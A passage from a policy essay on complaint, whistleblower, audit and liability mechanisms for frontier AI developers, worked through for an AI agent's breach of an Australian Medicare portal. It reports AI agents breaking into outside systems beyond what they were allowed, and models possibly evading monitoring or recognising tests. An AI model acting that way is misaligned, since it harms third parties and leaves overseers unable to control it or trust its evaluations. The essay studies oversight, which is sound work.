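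The objection holds for complaints made only after the damage is done, but people can sometimes see a disaster coming. Workers at Rana Plaza saw cracks in the building the day before it fell, and managers sent them back to their machines. A complaint mechanism that kept the factories shut for one more day would have done more good than any compensation fund.

### Complaints about danger

Some of the older mechanisms accept warnings about future harm. Under the Bangladesh Accord, workers could report a hazard to an inspector and refuse to enter an unsafe building. French judges can order a company to correct its vigilance plan before anyone has proved damage. The World Bank's Inspection Panel and Germany's BAFA also take complaints about harm that has not happened yet. National Contact Points (NCPs) are less consistent. The British NCP, for example, set aside fears about the Phulbari coal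 mine.

In most of these cases, the people at risk can see the danger, such as a crack in a wall or a mine planned for their valley. But a patient in Brisbane cannot see what a model is doing on a developer's servers, so early warnings about AI have to come mainly from people who work for or with the developer.

| Who | What she might notice | Where she can take it | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
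| Safety employee | A model that evades monitoring | State officials in the US, or the EU's AI Office | Her job depends on the company she reports |
| Other employee | A release that goes ahead before the tests are finished | The AI Office, or US officials if the company is breaking a law | California's AI law does not protect her |
| Contractor | Dangerous answers during training | The AI Office | California's AI law protects only employees |
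| Outside tester | A dangerous ability that the developer has played down | The developer, or the AI Office | Her contract may stop her from publishing |
| Downstream provider | The same failure at several customers | The AI Office's channel for such companies | It has to complain under its own name |

### The EU's two alarms

The European Commission opened a whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI developers can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Officials can send questions to anonymous whistleblowers through a secure inbox.

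Legal protection came later than the tool. The Commission said the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, would cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, most people who used it had to rely on confidentiality, which is weak protection in a team of five, where the manager can guess who knew about the problem. Even now, a researcher would probably struggle to enforce a European right against an employer in San Francisco.

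Article 90 of the AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can do the same if it suspects that a model belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated category, models with "systemic risk". The alert must give facts and reasons, but nobody needs to have suffered harm. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

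On paper, the scientists' alert is the most powerful early warning available, because the authority that receives it can take the model off the European market. Its weakness is that the scientists work outside the developer. They can ask the Commission to request information from the developer, but they have to justify the request, and the facts that would justify it may be in the developer's files. An employee's report could supply those facts if the AI Office passed them on to the scientists. It is unclear how often anyone has used either channel.

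### Three American laws

California, New York and Illinois now regulate frontier developers using the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table follows the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
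| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

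All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue at that level, and far less for the largest developers. A developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations does not have to report incidents involving it.

The short deadlines make the incident rules look more preventive than they are. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

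1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

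Only the fourth can occur before anyone is hurt. The threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is also high. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal probably would not have triggered a report in California, because it is not known to have injured anyone.

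Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency services office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. The law also requires large developers to send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before a model is released, but the developers write them and the public cannot see them.

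California's emergency services office has to report anonymised figures on incidents every year from January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, sets a first deadline of January 2029. Nobody can judge these channels properly until those figures exist, and even then a low number could mean that little went wrong or that few people reported incidents.

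### What employees can report

California's whistleblower rules are better suited to prevention than its incident rules. An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet and the company has broken no law. She can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter, except with any director a report accuses. If the company punishes her, she can sue for damages and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million fine.

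But these rights belong to a "covered employee", which the statute, as published by FindLaw, defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains the model isn't covered unless her job includes that work. Older California law protects her if she reports a breach of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A safety employee who fears for 30 patients may not be protected either, because the danger has to come from a risk that could hurt more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

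The Illinois bill defines covered employees the same way. Like California's law, it requires large developers to send monthly updates to anyone who reports internally, so that person at least learns whether anyone is investigating. New York's general whistleblower law is broader in one respect, because it protects contractors as well as employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

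A warning can also reach someone who has little power to act on it. The American laws rely mainly on fines, and California's does not let the emergency services office stop a release. The Illinois bill bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

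### What outside reviewers can establish

Auditors can look for danger without waiting for a victim or a whistleblower. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor can read unredacted documents. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, and it publishes the findings with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act and its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework, like most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored, could pass easily.

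Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of what to expect. METR (2026) first reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the survey alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

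A second review dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they did not change their conclusions at its request. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

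They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer in this position can test the company's reasoning, catch mistakes and warn readers that the public version is too flattering. But she cannot know what the company left out of the internal version, or be sure that the models behaved normally when Anthropic tested them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

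Companies can leave incidents out of their disclosures by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a batch. Staff found that batch in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for an outsider's visit had exposed an incident that the company's own investigation had missed, without a victim having to complain.

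On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work earlier and did not have that access.

Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material.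 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

More access would let METR check more of Anthropic's claims, but readers would be able to verify less of what METR reports. Anthropic's reason for redacting is fair, since a method for speeding up AI research might be dangerous if a rival obtained it. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could read the evidence without publishing it. METR cannot make a company do anything, and a company that disliked its findings could stop inviting it.

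Even full access would not provide a reliable test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or merely better at the tests. An auditor can assess fire safety by counting extinguishers because people know what puts out a fire, but researchers are still working out what to measure for loss of control over AI.

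### Liability, licences and bans

Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it, even if no one ever sues. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, an AI developer might not escape liability by showing that its competitors were just as careless.

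Deterrence weakens once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. If it cares only about money, it will spend up to $50 million a year to remove the risk, a hundredth of the expected harm.

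The nuclear industry has the same problem. A 1957 American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry, so victims should get some money quickly, but perhaps much less than they lost. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar bargain for AI. A federal body would certify developers, and those it certified would get a liability cap. They see advantages in compulsory certification but expect the industry to block it, and offer the cap as a way to make it acceptable. The cap would weaken deterrence further, so preventing a catastrophe would depend mostly on the certifier.

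A compulsory licence suits the worst risks better than a complaint does, because the developer has to argue that its model is safe before anyone is exposed to it. Aviation has a roughly similar system, in which makers of aircraft software must document it throughout development so that the authorities can check it. An AI licensing authority would lack aviation's long record of accidents and tests, so it might approve a dangerous model or reject a harmless one. A ban on the most dangerous kinds of development would not require such precise measurement of each model's risk, but any good those models might have done would be lost, and developers in countries without a ban could carry on.

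Neither licensing nor a ban would make complaints unnecessary. An authority with a few dozen inspectors would depend on employees to tell it when a developer was breaking the conditions of its licence or carrying out a banned training run in secret. For catastrophic risks, a complaint is most useful as a tip to an authority that can stop the work.

The United States has no such authority for AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins. The state laws may not last. Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have replaced.

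## How could a complaint process for frontier AI developers be built?

No body outside the courts that hears complaints about AI developers can read a developer's logs, decide who is right and make the developer pay the person it harmed. A parliament could create such a body. Governments and large customers could also write some of these powers into contracts, as brands and unions did in Bangladesh.

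### Who could supply each feature

The table takes the features that went with remedies in older industries and names someone who could supply each of them for AI.

| Feature | Who could supply it | Closest model | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory participation | A parliament, as a condition of doing business | Financial ombudsman schemes | A foreign developer may leave a small market |
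| Access to logs and test records | A regulator or safety institute with a right to inspect | The Bangladesh Accord's inspectors | Few people have the skills |
| An independent decision-maker | An ombudsman, or arbitrators under a contract | Financial ombudsmen | The developers would fund it |
| Deadlines | A statute or a contract | The US–Mexico labour mechanism | They need enough staff and a penalty for delay |
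| A remedy fund or insurance | Developers, through a levy or compulsory cover | Insurance for nuclear accidents | Nobody knows how large the claims will be |
| A penalty that matters | Market regulators, government buyers, and cloud or business customers | Brands that stop buying from a factory | Customers depend on the models |

Compulsory participation already works in finance. An Australian bank must belong to an independent complaints scheme to keep its licence. Customers can complain for free, and the scheme's decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. Customers give up their right to sue only after the scheme has decided what they are owed, which is much fairer than the deal Barrick offered the women of Porgera. An AI law could require the same of every developer with annual revenue above, say, $500 million, the threshold in the American state laws.

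Australia may soon have some of the other features. In November 2026 its government promised an AI safety regulator with power to penalise developers that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from. That question matters because a regulator can end up short of staff, as Germany's supply chain authority has.

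Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six obligations that the Australian government is considering for developers. They include maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, notifying the government and publishing safety frameworks. None would let a harmed person complain or receive compensation. The legislation is due in 2027, so the government still has time to add a complaint process.

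The government's review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". A conviction would not compensate a patient, but the prospect of having to prove it took reasonable steps would give a developer a good reason to keep its logs and answer warnings.

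Losing access to a market probably deters a developer more than a fine does. The EU's AI Office can already order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. Government buyers, such as health ministries, can write complaint terms into their next contracts without waiting for a new law. Cloud companies are less promising enforcers. The largest ones invest in AI developers or build rival models, so they would be punishing a business partner or a competitor.

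### Few developers and millions of users

No single customer matters as much to a leading AI developer as a big brand does to a Bangladeshi factory. Pressure from buyers therefore works on AI developers only if buyers act together, for example if several governments put the same clause in their contracts.

The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. The Bangladesh programme covers 1,766 factories, while a scheme for frontier developers might cover a dozen companies and could spend far more time on each. But customers who leave one developer have few others to choose from. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) add in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that one company's decision to hold back a system may achieve little if another company offers one instead. A penalty that customers could carry out, such as a freeze on new contracts,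 may be more effective than a threat to stop using a model altogether.

Harm from AI is often spread thinly over many people, who may not notice it. Hiring software at iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Most of them had no reason to suspect this, but one applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and the company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, less than $2,000 per applicant.

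Mediation between one complainant and one company cannot deal with cases like this. The process needs an investigator who can look for a pattern and a decision-maker who can award money to people who never complained. The EU lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of a group, and it has added the AI Act to the laws they can enforce.

A remedy fund suits this kind of harm because it can pay everyone a standard amount. The Dutch government offered €30,000 to each family that the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused of benefits fraud. Families who had lost more could ask for more. A flat payment is too high for some people and too low for others, but it spares thousands of them from proving their losses individually.

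### Who caused the harm, and who can see the evidence

It is harder to tell who is responsible when software rejects a job applicant than when a factory fires a woman for joining a union, because the employer, the software firm and the developer of the underlying model can all blame each other. The applicant might have been rejected without the software too. A developer, unlike TotalEnergies, can also fairly say that most uses of its product are harmless.

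One way to handle this uncertainty is to compensate people for a lost chance. Suppose software unlawfully rejects 100 equally qualified people for ten jobs, and each job would have been worth $20,000 more than what they found instead. Nobody can say which ten would have been hired. A decision-maker can still award each of the 100 people a tenth of $20,000, or $2,000, and the company pays the same total as if the ten were known.

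That method works better for groups than for a single death or serious injury. Those cases probably belong in court, where both sides can question experts. A complaint body could still help the family by obtaining the logs early and publishing its findings.

Independent fact-finding matters even more for AI than it did in the clothing industry. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that the developer knows more about how a system was trained, while the company using it knows more about its inputs and outputs. An investigator who can inspect only one of the two companies will often reach the wrong answer. If the developer had a duty to keep a log and it is missing, the scheme should also presume that the log would have counted against the developer.

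Some of this evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable. A payslip is of little use to a competitor, but a record of how a tester got a model to explain a weapon could help someone build one. In patent cases, courts already let outside lawyers and experts read secret documents that the other company's staff may not see, and a complaint body could do the same. The complainant would then have to accept a conclusion she could not fully check, so the body should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

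### When the model has changed

An AI developer may replace a model several times during a complaint, whereas a mine stays in place for investigators to visit. An NCP takes 29 months on average to handle a complaint, which is longer than many models stay in use, so deadlines for AI complaints have to be much shorter. A developer should also have to preserve the logs, and where possible a copy of the model, as soon as it learns of a complaint.

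An order to fix one model does little good if the next model has the same fault. The decision-maker could instead turn an upheld complaint into a test that later models must pass. Canada's privacy regulators did something similar when they got OpenAI to test whether its models would reveal the birth dates of public figures' children.

In one respect, problems with AI are easier to fix than problems in clothing factories, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. In Bangladesh, engineers have to check factory sprinklers building by building. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a complaint process for openly released models would have to rely more on compensation and on testing before release.

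### What others have proposed

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended an "AI ombudsman" in 2023. It would help people resolve complaints, direct them to the right regulator and tell the government which harms keep coming up. Existing ombudsmen could hire AI specialists, or a government could create a new office. Existing ombudsmen seem better placed to handle complaints about a refused loan or a hospital's mistake, because they already know the industry. A new office would be more useful for cases that don't belong to a single industry, such as an AI agent breaking into a public website.

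An ombudsman can help only people who know that AI was involved. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began using software to predict crime, but the public did not learn of it until October 2018. Some proposals would therefore require organisations to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision about them and how to contest it. That would help a job applicant, but not the owner of a website that an AI agent enters without permission.

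Allison-Hope, a consultant who wrote with four people from Google, wants AI rules to build on the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines instead of inventing new concepts. Both standards already rank harms by how many people they affect, how serious they are and whether they can be put right. The EU AI Act mentions neither standard. This approach would suit developers, because both standards are voluntary for companies. Unlike the Act, it would also commit them to providing a remedy when they cause or contribute to harm.

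Compensation would take longer under proposals for a global body. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, compared 17 international bodies and processes as possible models for the UN, including the nuclear inspectorate and the OECD Guidelines. They advised the UN to start with scientific research, monitoring risks and coordination, because governments did not yet agree enough on the other tasks. Venturini and Meira would give existing UN human rights bodies more money and stronger mandates to deal with AI. Both ideas could produce evidence that a complainant might use, but she would still need a national body that could order a payment.

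### The Medicare breach under three designs

The following example is illustrative and does not predict how any real complaint would end. Its dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

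OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it by email. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Suppose a patients' group tries to complain on 1 October. In the first column, it goes to an NCP. In the second, the portal is in Portugal instead, because the EU AI Act protects people in the EU. In the third, we assume that OpenAI and several government customers have already signed an Accord-style contract with patients' groups. The contract requires notice within 72 hours, gives an inspector access to logs, and sends disputes to a committee for 21 days and then to arbitration.

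| Step | NCP mediation | AI Office complaint | Accord-style contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may file | Anyone, including the patients' group | For a breach of the developer's own duties, only businesses that build on its models | The groups and governments that signed, while any patient can alert the inspector |
| Evidence | The tabled emails, and whatever OpenAI and Services Australia choose to share | Documents and model access that the AI Office demands | The agent's logs and the portal's own records |
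| Time | Until March 2029, at the NCPs' average speed | No deadline for a decision | A committee decision by 22 October, then perhaps two years of arbitration |
| Possible result | An agreement on faster warnings, or a critical statement | An order to reduce the risk, or a fine that goes to the state | Binding safeguards, costs for Services Australia, and payments to any patients whose data the agent exposed |

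The NCP is the easiest for the group to use and the weakest at getting evidence. The Australian and American NCPs would first have to agree on which should lead. If the American one did, it would make no finding on OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" to Services Australia, but it would not have to show the patients any of it.

The AI Office has the opposite problem. It can demand documents and test the model, but the Portuguese patients would need a software firm to complain or the EU's panel of scientists to send an alert. OpenAI might also argue that the Act's duties apply to models on the market and not to an agent it was still testing internally.

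Under the contract, the 72 hours would have started by 12 August, so Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The contract would not have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to discover the breach, unless it required the company to monitor its agents while they ran. The government would also have to provide a contact who is on duty at night and at weekends, so that someone reads the warning.

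Even the contract might not bring the patients any money. OpenAI and the government have both said they found no evidence that OpenAI's agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. The patients could still gain confirmation from an inspector who had read the agent's logs. The contract also looks best partly because its terms are hypothetical, and no developer has agreed to anything like it.

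Australia got some results faster than it would have under any of the three designs. By 29 September OpenAI had apologised and committed money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). In its apology, the company also offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

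Australia's prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive and threaten to legislate. A small clinic that suffered the same break-in could do neither, so it would need a complaint process far more than a government does.

### Floods of complaints and complaints from rivals

A free complaint process for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could attract many weak cases, partly because people can use the chatbot to write their complaints. If one in 100,000 users complained each year, a developer with 500 million users would receive 5,000 complaints, more than 40 times as many as all the NCPs together received in 2025.

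Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, gives some idea of what to expect. It receives about 3,300 privacy complaints a year and closes a significant majority without further action, sometimes because the company has already dealt with the problem and sometimes because there was no breach of privacy (OAIC, 2025). Of the 3,123 cases it finished in the year to June 2025, it passed 309 to independent dispute schemes, mainly for finance, telecommunications and insurance. AI developers have no scheme of their own to take the simpler cases.

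A complaint written by a machine may still be valid, and a chatbot may be the only help available to someone who can't afford a lawyer. A form with fields for what happened, when, and in which product would be a better filter than rejecting machine-written complaints. Software could then group similar complaints so that one investigation can answer many of them, but a person should make any decision to reject a complaint.

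The scheme could also charge people who file in bulk for profit. Since 2025, Britain's financial ombudsman has charged claims companies £250 for each case beyond a yearly free allowance, and refunded most of the fee if the customer wins. Customers who complain for themselves pay nothing.

A rival might secretly pay people to complain, either to damage a developer's reputation or to learn its secrets. The scheme could require complainants to say who is funding them, and it could keep confidential evidence from competitors. It should not reject a complaint just because a rival is behind it. American unions had their own interests in the Mexican cases, but the workers still received their back pay. A rival may also be one of the few outsiders with enough expertise to notice the problem.

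Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest developers. If 5,000 complaints a year cost an average of $2,000 each to handle, the total would be $10 million, or 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion. A start-up could not afford that, which is a good argument for a revenue threshold. Charging a developer for each case would encourage it to settle good claims early, but also to pay off bad ones because fighting them costs more. A levy based on revenue would avoid encouraging those payoffs, but it would weaken the incentive to settle good claims early. A combination of the two is probably best.

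The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, because a body that held security tests from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies and thieves. It could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive files on the developer's premises instead of collecting copies, and by giving access only to vetted staff. These precautions would slow investigations and make small mistakes harder to correct later. Most complaints, such as those about a wrongly blocked account or a false statement about someone, would not require those files.

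### The risk of an antitrust lawsuit

Antitrust law would also be a problem for developers that set up a scheme together, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Some developers are already in court over what they said about safety.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

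Amodei's essay said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives supporting the same idea in public is not obviously one. Developers who joined a complaint scheme could not use that defence, because the scheme would be a written agreement. They could instead argue that it compensates people and does not make anybody's product slower or worse. The scheme could publish evidence that it benefits consumers, which would be much harder to produce for a promise to slow down.

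Sharing the cost of an ombudsman looks fairly safe. A joint promise to withdraw any model that fails an investigation looks riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy and so more closely resembles the alleged slowdown. The Accord's strongest penalty is also risky, since large customers that agree to stop buying from one developer could face a claim that they had organised a boycott. The waiver Amodei asked for was for conversations, so it might not cover either agreement.

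The scheme could lower the risk by forbidding members to discuss prices or release dates, and by having an independent body hold each developer's evidence and choose the penalties. Each customer could also sign its own contract with that body and decide for itself whether to stop buying. That would make a boycott harder to allege, but it would also make the penalty less certain, and the Accord's threat was believable largely because its penalty was certain.

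A company that does not want to join can use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether its fear of a lawsuit is genuine. A law requiring developers to take part would remove the excuse. The subscribers who are suing do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Until such a law exists, a single government can require its AI suppliers to accept an independent complaint process, without any supplier having to agree on anything with a competitor.
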